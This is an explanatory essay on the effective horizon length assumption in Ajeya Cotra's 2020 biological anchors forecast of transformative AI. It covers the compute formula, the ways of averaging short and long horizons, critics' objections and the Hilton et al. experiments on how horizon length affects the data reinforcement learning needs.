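# The Effective Horizon Length Assumption in Compute-Based Forecasts of Transformative AI

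## How the 2020 report turned brain estimates into training compute

Effective horizon length is the amount of experience a model has to work through before anyone can tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) used it as one factor in estimating how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that speeds up economic growth roughly tenfold. The estimate was about 1e31 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 31 zeros) with a horizon of seconds or minutes, and about 1e38, or ten million times as many, with a horizon of around a year.

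Cotra wrote the 2020 report at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and released it as a draft. In the announcement post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and did not yet represent the foundation's view. Still, *Grokking bioanchors*, a visual summary published by Epoch AI in 2022, notes that the results had already informed work on AI governance and had probably influenced many AI safety researchers.

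### The question and its units

Cotra wanted to estimate the year in which an AI project might first be able to afford the computation needed to train a single transformative model. This meant estimating how much computation the training would take with the algorithms and architectures of 2020, and when somebody could pay for it, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Trends in prices and spending provide some basis for projecting affordability. There was no such trend for the training requirement, so Cotra turned to the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence, and asked how much computation it would take to train something comparable. Horizon length affects only the training requirement. Combining that requirement with the affordability projections gave a median date of about 2050.

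The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft, took about 1e23 FLOP to train and was the most compute-intensive training run of 2019. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 1e17 FLOP in 2020, which she thought was a little optimistic. At that price, 1e31 FLOP would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world's output for the year, and 1e38 FLOP would have cost ten million times more. Even the low end of the range was therefore far from affordable in 2020, and the time needed for prices and algorithms to improve enough differs greatly between the two ends.

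The report measures a model's experience in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the amount of data a human would take one second to process. For text, this is about three tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra converts to about 100 billion subjective seconds, or roughly 3,000 years of reading. A computer can run a model through thousands of subjective seconds in one real second, and Cotra expected that a training run with long horizons would need something like this speed to avoid taking too long.

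Some kinds of training turn experience into a usable signal faster than others. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token in a large body of text. The text contains the correct token, so every prediction is scored immediately, and the training algorithm can adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) after very little data.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model acts and receives a reward for the results. One complete attempt, from start to reward, is an episode. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) describes a typical case, the shooting game StarPilot. The agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. The episode ends there or when an enemy destroys the agent. RL generally has no equivalent of the score that pretraining attaches to every token. Total reward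 also doesn't rise evenly with skill. According to the paper, averaging 5 or 10 points takes some ability to aim and dodge, and averaging 15 or 20 takes little more.

### What effective horizon length measures

Cotra's definition, which AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reproduces, covers all kinds of training. The effective horizon length is how much data, in subjective seconds, a slightly perturbed model must process on average before one can tell, at some fixed level of confidence, whether the perturbation improved or worsened performance.

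Several things make that amount larger. Feedback may be sparse. For example, a model that gets one grade for a whole essay has to finish the essay before it can learn anything from the grade. Feedback may also be a noisy or biased proxy for what matters, as when a customer's rating of a phone call is used to judge whether the call solved their problem. Some actions take a long time to have their effects, so a good hiring decision and a bad one can look alike for months. Luck can also affect results, so a single success is weak evidence and it takes many attempts to get a reliable average. Finally, some inputs are rare but very important, and two models can look equally good until such an input appears. For these reasons, Cotra expected RL problems to have longer horizons than pretraining, though with a lot of variation within each.

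The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. Cotra's example is a model that handles customer service calls. Cotra's best guess for its horizon was well below the cautious guess of a few minutes, the length of a call. Much of what such a model has to learn is how to produce grammatical, vaguely sensible English, for which the horizon is closer to a single token. Many replies also depend only on what the customer has just said.

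This means that the effective horizon length of a realistic problem is an average over many skills, and the answer depends heavily on how the averaging goes. Cotra illustrates this with a simulated creature that must learn to control a complicated body, and that gets its only reward for moving left for 10,000 steps. Learning to move at all takes a large number *N* of examples with a horizon of 1 step. Learning to keep left takes a small number *M* of examples with a horizon of 10,000. The average is

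$$\frac{N \times 1 + M \times 10^4}{N + M}$$

With a million examples of moving and a hundred of keeping left, the effective horizon length is about 2 steps, even though the reward arrives after 10,000. Cotra was unsure how closely real training resembles this example, since nobody knows how to determine what fraction of a model's capacity goes to each skill.

The average is very different if a fixed fraction of the training data must consist of long experiences because the model cannot learn the relevant ability any other way. If 1% of the data must have a horizon of a year, the average horizon is at least 1% of a year, or about 3.7 days, however short the other horizons are.

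Cotra also tried a compromise in which skills learned over short times carry over partly to longer ones. A share *q* of the data goes to a timescale of 1 second, the same share of the remainder goes to 10 seconds, and so on up to 1 billion seconds (about 32 years), which gets whatever is left. With *q* = 0.8, the average timescale is 15 minutes. With *q* = 0.2, it is 4.4 years, nearly all of it from the 13% or so of the data left for the longest timescale. Both values of *q* look reasonable enough, but the averages they give differ by a factor of about 150,000. Cotra began the project leaning towards thinking that long experiences would dominate the average, and finished it "very uncertain".

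### The formula

Cotra multiplies the length of an effective horizon by the cost of a second and by the number of horizons the model needs:

$$\text{Train FLOP} = F \times H \times K \times P^{\alpha}$$

*F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, and *H* is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. *F* × *H* is therefore the number of FLOP needed per data point. *P* is the model's parameter count, and *K* and *α* determine how many data points a model of that size needs.

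For *F*, Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 1e15 FLOP per second. The central value for a transformative model is ten times that, 1e16, a modest allowance for how the architectures of 2020 seemed to compare with the brain. The uncertainty around this value is wide. *F* affects training compute both directly and through the amount of data, because a model that computes more per second usually has more parameters and so needs more data. Cotra estimated that raising *F* tenfold raises training compute roughly a hundredfold.

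Cotra estimated *P* from *F* using the ratio of compute to parameters in existing neural networks. A typical network does between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, which is one run from input to output. Cotra guessed that a transformative model working at human speed would need between 0.1 and 10 forward passes per second, and checked this against several human rates. The brain's synapses each fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second. People speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4. Human reaction times range from about 250 milliseconds down to 100 for fighter pilots and the best video game players. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 1e16 FLOP per second would have between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. Researchers have a reason to keep the parameter count low, because models with fewer parameters need less data.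 Cotra therefore chose a ratio of about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which puts *P* at around 3e14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

Cotra drew on theory and existing models to argue that the number of data points needed for training grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters *P*, as *K* × *P*^0.8. With *K* = 1,700, a model with 3e14 parameters needs about 6.5e14 data points, or roughly two per parameter.

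A data point in this formula is one effective horizon of experience, so the model needs 6.5e14 seconds of experience if *H* is one second and 6.5e14 years if *H* is one year. A year of experience surely contains more to learn from than a second, but the formula uses the same number of data points for both, so training compute rises in direct proportion to *H*.

The estimated exponent changed in 2022, when DeepMind trained over 400 language models and found that the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the number of parameters, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) posted the paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for discussion and asked what it implied for Cotra's estimates. Jacob Hilton replied that, for a model 100,000 times larger than those of the day, the change would raise the estimated training compute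 about tenfold. As nostalgebraist pointed out, DeepMind's result raised Cotra's estimate even though it showed developers how to get a better model from the same compute, because model size in the formula is based on the brain and does not shrink when training methods improve. Cotra had already given considerable probability to exponents of 1 and above, and a factor of ten is small compared with the factor of ten million between short and long horizons.

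Cotra left out the computation needed to run the environment in which the model trains. This is harmless for text, since reading out the next token takes almost no computation, but it is less clear for RL in a rich simulated world. Cotra notes, in a passage quoted by a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, that game-playing agents of the time used about as much computation as the games they played, but judges that the model would probably still account for most of the computation.

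### The formula with numbers in it

The central values give a cost for each second of horizon:

$$10^{16} \times 1700 \times (3 \times 10^{14})^{0.8} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{30} \text{ FLOP}$$

The rest of the estimate depends on how many seconds *H* is. Cotra considered every value from 1 subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and divided them, "somewhat arbitrarily", into three ranges that each span a factor of a thousand. Within each range the probability is log-uniform, meaning that every tenfold step is equally likely, so the midpoint is the geometric mean of the two ends.

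| Range | Subjective seconds | Midpoint | Formula at the midpoint | Median in the 2020 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1e3 | 32 seconds | 2e32 FLOP | 1e31 FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 1e3 to 1e6 | 8.8 hours | 2e35 FLOP | 3e34 FLOP |
| Long horizon | 1e6 to 1e9 | about 1 year | 2e38 FLOP | 1e38 FLOP |

Cotra's medians are lower than the single-value results, by a factor of about 20 for short horizons, 7 for medium and 2 for long. The medians come from full probability distributions over the inputs, whereas the formula column multiplies one central value of each. Cotra does not break down the difference when discussing the medians, so the two columns are best read as separate estimates of the same thing. In both, moving up one horizon range raises the compute estimate by a factor of a thousand or more, which is the most important result here.

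The 2020 report also misstates the lower end of the long range as 8.8 subjective hours, which is the midpoint of the medium range. A range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have its midpoint at about two months. Cotra's stated midpoint of one year and the range's thousandfold width both require it to start at 1e6 seconds, or about 12 days, as in Epoch AI's summary.

Cotra also applies the formula to a much smaller model, one that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She sets *H* to one hour, since a person needs hours to get good at a new game. The model is larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The result is about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. (The printed calculation uses 1e11 for *P*, which would give about 4e26 FLOP, but the stated result follows from 3e9.) Cotra thought nobody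 had built such a model by 2020 because it would be worth too little to justify this price.

### How much weight long horizons got

The three horizon ranges were half of a set of six hypotheses. The other three start from a different biological quantity:

- Under the lifetime anchor, training takes about as much computation as a human brain performs from birth to age 32, which is 1e24 FLOP and which Cotra scaled up about a thousandfold because artificial systems learn less efficiently.
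- Under the genome anchor, the model runs at the same speed as in the formula above but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5e8, and trains with horizons of 1 to 32 years, for a median of 3e33 FLOP.
- Under the evolution anchor, training takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared, about 1e41 FLOP.

Before combining the six distributions, Cotra lowered the probability that transformative AI would require only as much computation as companies could already afford. If a training run the size of AlphaStar's were enough, somebody would presumably have built it. Cotra therefore set the probability of anything below 1e23 FLOP to zero and reduced the probabilities between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, moving its median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP, and about 10% of the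 short-horizon anchor's distribution. The other four barely changed.

Cotra then gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 20% to short horizons, 10% to the genome anchor, 30% to medium horizons, 15% to long horizons and 10% to the evolution anchor. The last 10% went to the possibility that the true requirement is larger than any of them, which the forecast treats as no transformative AI this century. (Epoch AI's summary has 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones, and slightly different medians.)

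The 2020 report treated long horizons as one possibility, giving them 15% of the weight, or 25% if one adds the genome anchor, which also needs horizons of a year or more. Short horizons alone got 20%, partly because several researchers had told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. Medium horizons got the most weight. Cotra reasoned that if the horizon looked like many months at first, some mix of human feedback, breaking problems into steps and skills carrying over from short tasks could plausibly make it 100 to 1,000 times shorter. She thought it less likely that the horizon could be cut by the further factor of 1,000 needed to reach the short range.

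Long horizons were the argument's starting point for those reductions. Cotra called them a "naive" default, reasoning that natural selection had shaped the human ability to learn quickly over generations lasting months or years, and said this view erred on the conservative side. Cotra also called horizon length "my biggest source of uncertainty", and thought that differing intuitions about how to average over short and long skills explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people consulted for the report.

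## The argument that training needs episodes lasting months or years

The case for long horizons starts from how slowly neural networks learn compared with people. Cotra set it out in three numbered steps, some of which bundle several claims together. Unbundled, the argument goes like this:

1. A transformative model must be able to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a human.
2. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, learns much less efficiently than that, and researchers are unlikely to write a far better learning algorithm by hand any time soon.
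3. Researchers will therefore have to train a model to be a good learner.
4. Natural selection made humans good learners over a very large number of generations.
5. Telling which of two similar models is the better learner may therefore take about as much experience as one generation, which means months or years.

### From slow learning to long episodes

The need for human-like learning comes from the definition of transformative AI. For a model trained in 2020 to speed up growth tenfold, the economy would have had to double by about 2024. Cotra saw two ways for a single model to do that. It could take over a wide range of jobs, but it would then have to learn each one about as fast as a new employee does. Or it could speed up research on some other powerful technology, such as atomically precise manufacturing, by much more than tenfold. Human researchers couldn't keep up, so the model would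 have to learn its way through a new field with very little help. Either way, it would keep encountering things its training data did not cover.

Gradient descent seemed to learn far less efficiently than people do. Professional players of StarCraft, or of the team battle game Dota, usually train for a few years. AlphaStar played StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years, and OpenAI Five played Dota for 7,000. If a professional takes four years, AlphaStar needed 100,000 times as much play. Human players also draw on other experience, but even counting twenty years of childhood leaves a more than 10,000-fold gap. Cotra suggested that people learn faster because they can reason about what information means and what it should change, whereas gradient descent applies the same update rule to every data point. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient,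 so she doubted that anybody would soon write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person.

The alternative is meta-learning, which uses a simple algorithm such as gradient descent to find a model that has its own, better way of learning. The model learns a skill, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that it learns skills faster. Nobody can tell whether an adjustment helped until the model has made some progress on a skill. That takes longer than scoring a text predictor, which can be done after one token, and this delay is the reason given for a long horizon.

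Cotra estimated the delay by looking at animal evolution. Bees, mice, octopuses and crows can learn tricks that their ancestors had no use for. Larger animals can learn complicated tasks over long periods. Dogs, for example, take months to learn to guide blind people, herd sheep or find drugs. Cotra inferred that, over hundreds of millions of generations, natural selection had tuned brain architecture, motivation, attention and childhood development for learning. The average generation probably lasted several months or years, so she took this as a first guess at the horizon for meta-learning, and possibly for other mental abilities that selection favoured.

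Unlike the evolution anchor, this argument takes only the length of one data point from evolution, and not the total amount of computation.

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra described such a data point as an animal's whole life, at the end of which it has either reproduced or not.

Filan suggested that horizon length sounded a lot like noise in the training signal. Cotra thought the two were related but worth distinguishing. Suppose an image classifier receives feedback on only 1% of its guesses. It needs many more images, but it can process them all at once because no guess depends on another. Making coffee may give clearer feedback, even perfectly clear feedback, but it has a longer horizon because the model has to walk to the kitchen, put the pot on, wait and pour before there is any result.

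Filan asked why the difference between the two problems mattered for an estimate of total computation, since both raise it. Cotra answered that she had estimated data needs from existing tasks. She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy, but horizons already seemed to be growing. In 2015, researchers trained agents on Atari games so that only rewards within about the next 7 seconds counted. By 2020, the equivalent for Dota and StarCraft was 5 to 10 minutes. This is some evidence that horizons are growing, but much weaker evidence for horizons of a year, which is about 50,000 times longer than ten minutes.

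### Which premises are empirical

The gap in learning efficiency is the best-supported part of the argument, because the figures for AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are counts of how much they played. The prediction that nobody would soon close the gap by designing a better algorithm by hand is based on a long record of failed attempts, and one good algorithm could prove it wrong.

The claim that a transformative model must learn like a human is a judgement about the economy, and Cotra made it only about a single model transforming the economy by itself. She told Filan that several specialised models might together do this sooner. She also thought that models trained with short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the valuable work people do. Her examples included telemarketing, booking appointments, routine coding, hunting down citations, and repetitive factory work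 that needs dexterity, such as tying knots. How far such automation could go without a human-like learner was an open question.

The step to meta-learning was hard to test in 2020. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, but Cotra noted that these were mostly tasks people could do in under a minute from the description alone. She knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning something that takes a person several minutes. She attributed this to models having been too small and horizons too short. Her explanation fits the evidence, but so does the simpler one that meta-learning didn't work very well.

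Cotra did treat the missing results as substantial evidence against the genome anchor. That anchor assumes that whatever has to be learned over long horizons is small enough to fit in a genome, and a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. On that assumption, training a model to learn new video games as fast as a person would have cost under $3 million, compared with her estimate of $200 million for an ordinary neural network. Researchers had tried meta-learning but had produced nothing close to such a model.

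The argument is weakest in its claim about generations, which rests on analogy. An animal's reproductive success is a poor test of learning because it also reflects luck, health and strength. Researchers can test learning directly by giving two models the same new task and seeing which improves faster. Cotra's video-game example has a horizon of one hour, which comes from the game, even though the human ability to learn games came from the same long history of selection. Cotra also expected a mouse-sized model trained specifically to learn new things to be substantially better at it than real mice, since selection had optimised mice for surviving and reproducing.

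A generation looks more like an upper limit on the horizon than a typical value, at least for skills that people learn in hours or weeks. Cotra set the top of her long range at 32 years, above the age at which people in the ancestral environment would have grown up and had children. The analogy is stronger for skills like mastering a field of research, which takes years, and it isn't obvious what quick test would identify who will be good at it.

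### The training run Cotra pictured

Nobody had trained a model with year-long episodes, so Cotra sketched what it might look like. Researchers would put many copies of one agent in varied, rich simulated worlds, where the copies compete and cooperate for reward. This would extend self-play, in which programs learn games by playing against themselves, to many players and episodes that last several subjective years. Over many such episodes, RL or a process modelled on evolution would push the agent towards whatever earns the most total reward in an average episode.

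The hope is to recreate an arms race in intelligence. On one account of human evolution, people who were slightly cleverer than their neighbours won more allies, because they were more persuasive and useful, and could more easily deceive and defeat their enemies. As everyone got cleverer, staying ahead took more intelligence. OpenAI had already tried something similar on a very small scale, with teams of agents playing hide-and-seek in a simple simulated world. Over many games, the agents developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

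A model could also do ordinary work, without competing, and wait a long time for feedback. Cotra imagined one spending a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judged the result. At machine speed, those years might take a few hours. People could take part in only a tiny fraction of this training, because they would be thousands of times too slow.

Filan wondered whether training would take too long even for someone who could pay for it. At 1e20 operations per second, a run of 1e30 FLOP takes about 100,000 days. Cotra hadn't looked into this much, but she pointed to research showing how much of training can happen in parallel. With 100 million data points, it is often most effective to process 100,000 at a time, which leaves 1,000 sequential steps. If each step takes a subjective year, a model running 1,000 times faster than a person would finish in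 about a year. Cotra was fairly unsure whether this would work for the longest horizons.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

After making the case for long horizons, Cotra gave a longer list of reasons why researchers might avoid them. Many involve replacing the long-run result with something that is available sooner. Adults do this when they praise a child for doing homework or brushing teeth on the same day, even though the benefits arrive years later. People could similarly reward a model's individual actions, or have it imitate records of experts at work, without waiting for the outcome. This works only if they know which actions lead to good outcomes. It could also require little human effort, if recognising a good action takes a much smaller model than performing one. Researchers could then train a small reward model on a modest number of human judgements and use it to grade a large model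 as often as they liked.

People also reach long-range decisions through short steps of reasoning. In Cotra's example, a founder decides to sell a company because the offer is probably more than the company is worth. To be worth that much, it would need far more users, and the founder has no good ideas for finding them. Each thought is brief, so a model can learn to produce such thoughts with a short horizon. Researchers can then have the model string many thoughts together, or search through many possible chains, to reach a better conclusion than it could reach at once. They then train the model to give that conclusion directly, and repeat the process with the improved model. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games this way. A search through possible continuations found better moves than the network's first guess, and the network then learned to guess those moves. Cotra cites Paul Christiano's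 proposal to do the same for reasoning in general, which he calls iterated distillation and amplification.

Some skills learned on short tasks may generalise to longer ones without further training. A large enough model that practises arithmetic on longer and longer numbers would probably learn to do sums of any length, because the simplest way to do well on all of them is to learn the rules. Cotra expected at least some generalisation of this kind in general, since people can plan for outcomes more than a generation away, further ahead than natural selection could have trained them to plan.

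Long-range skills may also need fewer examples, as with the simulated creature that mostly has to learn how to move and only then which way to go. OpenAI Five suggests that this can happen in a real game. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but Cotra put the system's horizon at about 2 minutes, well below the figure she later gave Filan. OpenAI Five was excellent at fast combat and mediocre at whole-game strategy, which was enough to beat humans.

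Much valuable work also consists of short tasks. A venture capitalist looks at one company at a time and decides whether to invest. A model that was very good at this part of the job would be worth a lot, even if it couldn't keep up professional relationships for years. Law, consulting, IT, security and medicine all include work of this kind. Sometimes the outcome takes years, but the agent only has to act at the beginning. Cotra expected that simulating the wait would take much less computation than running the model through it.

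These methods can be combined. In Cotra's example, most of the skills a model learns from five-minute tasks carry over to work that takes hours or days. A small number of day-long examples might teach it most of what it still lacks, and human feedback or chains of reasoning might supply some of the rest. People could do whatever the model still couldn't. Combining the methods would take a lot of infrastructure and know-how, so she found it more plausible that researchers could reduce the horizon to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She noted that a more accurate forecast would shift probability towards short horizons over time. Because hers did not, it is biased towards later dates.

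### Averaging short and long horizons

Even with these methods, some of the training may need long episodes, in which case the average episode length matters. Cotra had heard three main views about what that average would be.

Some people expected short horizons to dominate. They thought that learning to predict what comes next accounts for almost all the difficulty and compute in training. A model that does this well would pick up concepts that are useful for nearly everything, so it would need very little extra training to reach human level on a particular job.

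Others thought that a fixed share of the data points would have to be long, especially in the data for learning to learn. If 10% of data points must last a year, the average horizon is at least five weeks, compared with 3.7 days if only 1% must last that long. Cotra points out that spreading the data points evenly across timescales also produces a long average horizon. If a tenth of them last 1 second, a tenth last 10 seconds, and so on up to 1 billion seconds, the average is about 3.5 years.

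The remaining view is the compromise in which skills carry over partly from each timescale to the next. Cotra's model of it has ten levels, from 1 second to 1e9 seconds, with a share *q* of the remaining data points at each level and whatever is left at the last. Written out, the average is

$$H = \sum_{i=0}^{8} q(1-q)^i \times 10^i + (1-q)^9 \times 10^9$$

Going up one level makes each data point ten times longer and multiplies the number of data points by 1 − *q*, so each level up to the ninth adds 10(1 − *q*) times as much to the average as the level below. With *q* = 0.8 the contribution doubles at each level, and with *q* = 0.5 it grows fivefold. It stops growing only when *q* reaches 0.9. Cotra gave results for 0.2 and 0.8, and the other rows here use the same formula.

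| *q* | Data points at the 32-year level | Average horizon | Share of the average from that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 in 7 | 4.4 years | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 512 | 25 days | 89% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 51,000 | 7.4 hours | 74% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | 56% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1 billion | 9 seconds | 11% |

With *q* = 0.8, only one in two million data points lasts 32 years, but those data points account for more than half of the average. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.8 moves the average from Cotra's long range to her short one, which lowers the compute estimate by a factor of about 2,400. Nobody in 2020 had a way to measure *q*. The average also depends on the length of the longest level. If that is 1e8 seconds, or about three years, the average for *q* = 0.2 falls from 4.4 years to less than seven months.

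### Objections and replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, was an early critic. In a review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*, he called the 2020 report the best thing anyone had written on the subject and said all discussion of AI timelines should start from its framework. But he thought its estimates of training compute should be "substantially to the left", meaning lower. Elsewhere he described the argument about learning efficiency as legitimate but not very convincing, because somebody could have argued in much the same way about how to control an aeroplane in 1900, three years before the Wright brothers flew. Birds are extremely good at controlling their flight, and they too are the product of a very long period of selection.

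A defender of the 2020 report's weights later used the comparison with evolution to support them. If skill at short tasks also produced long-term planning, bees and mice should have become general long-term planners, but they didn't. AI would also be an unusual case of engineers doing far better than evolution. Cotra had made a related point to Filan. Eyes are sharper and more compact than cameras and take fewer resources to make, while solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. The defender accepted that evolution and engineers work under different constraints, which limits how much the comparison can show. For example, mice may lack long-term plans because such plans are no use to an animal that lives for a year or two.

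Kokotajlo also argued that the brain seems to have a tiny horizon, perhaps a second, since it updates constantly. One reader, who had talked the report through with Cotra, replied that this confuses the task with the learning algorithm. The reader argued that the horizon belongs to the task, and that without it the forecast could not represent that being a good personal assistant is harder than summarising a document. Kokotajlo answered by quoting Cotra's definition, which concerns the data needed to tell whether a change to a model helped. The reader conceded that the definition fitted Kokotajlo's interpretation.

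Kokotajlo seems to be right that the horizon depends on the training method as well as the task, because human feedback and chains of reasoning can shorten it without changing what the finished model has to do. The reader's worry still has some merit, because the formula doesn't account for a task's difficulty anywhere else. The two eventually agreed that a model could train mostly on short-horizon prediction and then a little on long tasks, which would keep the average horizon short. Kokotajlo put 50% on short horizons, 20% on medium and 10% on long. The reader's figures were 30%, 40% and 10%, so they disagreed less than it had first seemed.

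Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, objected to how Cotra compared evolution with machine learning. Cotra's argument treats one animal's life as one data point, but Byrnes thought it corresponds to an entire training run, because almost everything an adult knows comes from learning within that life. On his view, the genome is more like hyperparameters, the handful of settings that researchers choose before training starts. Researchers choose these by experimenting with small models, studying what went wrong and extrapolating, so they don't need millions of full-size runs. Byrnes believed that OpenAI had trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once. He guessed that 10 to 100 full-size runs would be enough, which would put the total computation at only 10 to 100 times that of a single lifetime.

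David Roodman, an economist who reviewed the draft in April 2020, arrived at a similar structure. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* quotes his proposal to model two levels of training together. One level is training a single network, which corresponds to an animal growing up. The other is searching for good hyperparameters, which corresponds to evolution in nature and, in AI, to researchers trying out designs. Each complete training run would be one step in that search.

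Cotra gave a partial answer in her interview with Filan. She doubted that a model could learn as much from a lifetime as a person does, because researchers had trained many models on many tasks and the models always took longer to learn than humans. She was also sceptical of two-stage searches, in which one process looks for a good learner and another does the learning. Few researchers used them, and related attempts to automate the design of neural networks hadn't worked that well. These points suggest that a learner as good as a human baby would be hard to find, but they don't show that each step of the search has to last a generation. Byrnes and Roodman make the stronger case on this narrower point, because a child gets feedback all the time and others can see whether it is learning long before it grows up.

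Roodman also objected to the way Cotra combined her hypotheses, which was to take a weighted average of their probability distributions. He thought that if they all estimate the same quantity, it would be better in principle to multiply the distributions, which favours values that are at least somewhat likely under every hypothesis. Commenters on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* replied that the hypotheses are competing descriptions of the first transformative model. That model may need short horizons or long ones, but it can't need both, so multiplying the distributions makes no sense. The commenters are right about this, but their reply doesn't affect Roodman's two-level model.

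Another critic doubted that the horizon was a real factor in training. If it were, he argued, papers on how training scales would already be reporting it. Kokotajlo gave this appeal to the literature no weight and wanted an argument about how training works. In the discussion of the draft, Cotra agreed that it was very uncertain whether compute rises in proportion to the horizon, and said this had led her to put more weight on short horizons. But she predicted proportional growth in clean, artificial cases. For example, she expected that putting a blank screen between every two frames of an Atari game would double the compute needed for training. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* later described an experiment in which training needed less compute than proportionality would suggest, though the experiment did not address the effect of sparse rewards.

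## Controlled experiments on how horizon affects the data reinforcement learning needs

In Cotra's formula, a horizon ten times as long requires ten times as much training data. Hilton and colleagues tested this by lengthening the horizon while keeping the task the same. They found that the data requirement has a constant part and a part that grows with the horizon, so lengthening a short horizon increases the data needed by less than the formula implies.

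### Labelling digits with delayed credit

At each step of the task, an agent sees a random handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of such images, and has to name it. It immediately gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. There are no episodes, and the agent's answer doesn't affect which digit comes next.

The researchers lengthened the horizon by changing how the training algorithm assigns credit. RL algorithms usually judge an action partly by the rewards that follow it, and two settings control how much those later rewards count. With a discount of *γ*, a reward *k* steps later has a weight of *γ*^*k*. A credit parameter, *λ*, can reduce the weights further by relying on the algorithm's own predictions instead of the actual later rewards. Hilton and colleagues set *λ* to 1, which turns this off, and chose the discount to match a horizon of *h* steps:

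$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{2}{h+1}$$

The experiments used values of *h* from 1 to 256. When *h* is 1, *γ* is 0 and each label gets credit only for its own reward. When *h* is 256, *γ* is about 0.992 and each label also gets credit for the rewards on hundreds of later digits.

Those later rewards have nothing to do with the label, so they only add noise. Suppose the agent labels a 7 as a 1 and then happens to get the next twenty digits right. With a long horizon, the algorithm may reinforce the mistake because a good run followed it. The noise averages out, but only over many examples.

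The paper's Proposition 1 gives the size of the effect. The algorithm learns to predict the average of the later rewards and subtracts it, which leaves only their random variation. Because the digits are independent, the variances add up. A reward with weight *γ*^*k* contributes *γ*^(2*k*) times the variance of a single reward, so the total is

$$\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \gamma^6 + \dots = \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

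This is 0 for *h* = 1, about 3.5 for *h* = 16 and 63.5 for *h* = 256. The noise carries over into the policy gradient, which is the algorithm's estimate of how to adjust the model's parameters. The covariance of that estimate, a measure of how noisy it is, is approximately

$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right)$$

Here Σ is the noise that remains even when every reward is credited to the right action, since the digits and the agent's guesses are random. Π determines how much noise the misplaced credit adds. Neither depends on *h*. Averaging over twice as many samples offsets a doubling of the variance, so the number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy should be a constant plus a term proportional to *h*, apart from the small 1/*h* term.

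To check this, Hilton and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on about 34 million digits each and counted how many digits each network needed to reach 99% accuracy. The counts followed the prediction closely, though less so for short horizons and large networks. At the shortest horizons, the count even fell slightly as *h* rose, and the researchers suspected that poorly tuned training settings were the cause.

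Some made-up numbers show why the constant matters. Suppose that training takes 100 units of data plus 1 unit for each step of horizon:

| Horizon in steps | Data needed | Compared with a horizon of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1 |
| 10 | 110 | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 11 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 times |

With these made-up numbers, the first hundredfold increase in horizon only doubles the data, while going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 raises it about ninefold, nearly in proportion. For a network of 500,000 parameters, the paper's fitted curves imply that raising *h* from 1 to 256 makes efficient training take about four times as much compute, close to the 3.5 times that the made-up numbers give.

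### How the best model size changes

The experiment also bears on how data needs grow with model size. For a given compute budget, developers can train a large model on a little data or a small model on a lot. Hilton and colleagues found that the best size grows as a power of the budget. Lengthening the horizon mostly increased the budget each model size needed and changed the exponent little.

The fitted exponent did fall, from 0.80 at *h* = 1 to 0.66 at *h* = 256. If this effect were real, the lower exponent would multiply the data requirement by about 200 when extrapolating from a million parameters to 3e14, as far as Cotra's forecast does, on top of the direct effect of the horizon. But the researchers think 0.66 is probably too low. At long horizons, their larger networks had not trained long enough to become efficient, so that part of the curve is an extrapolation. They also used one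 learning-rate schedule for all compute budgets, which can distort exponents, and they advise against relying on the precise values.

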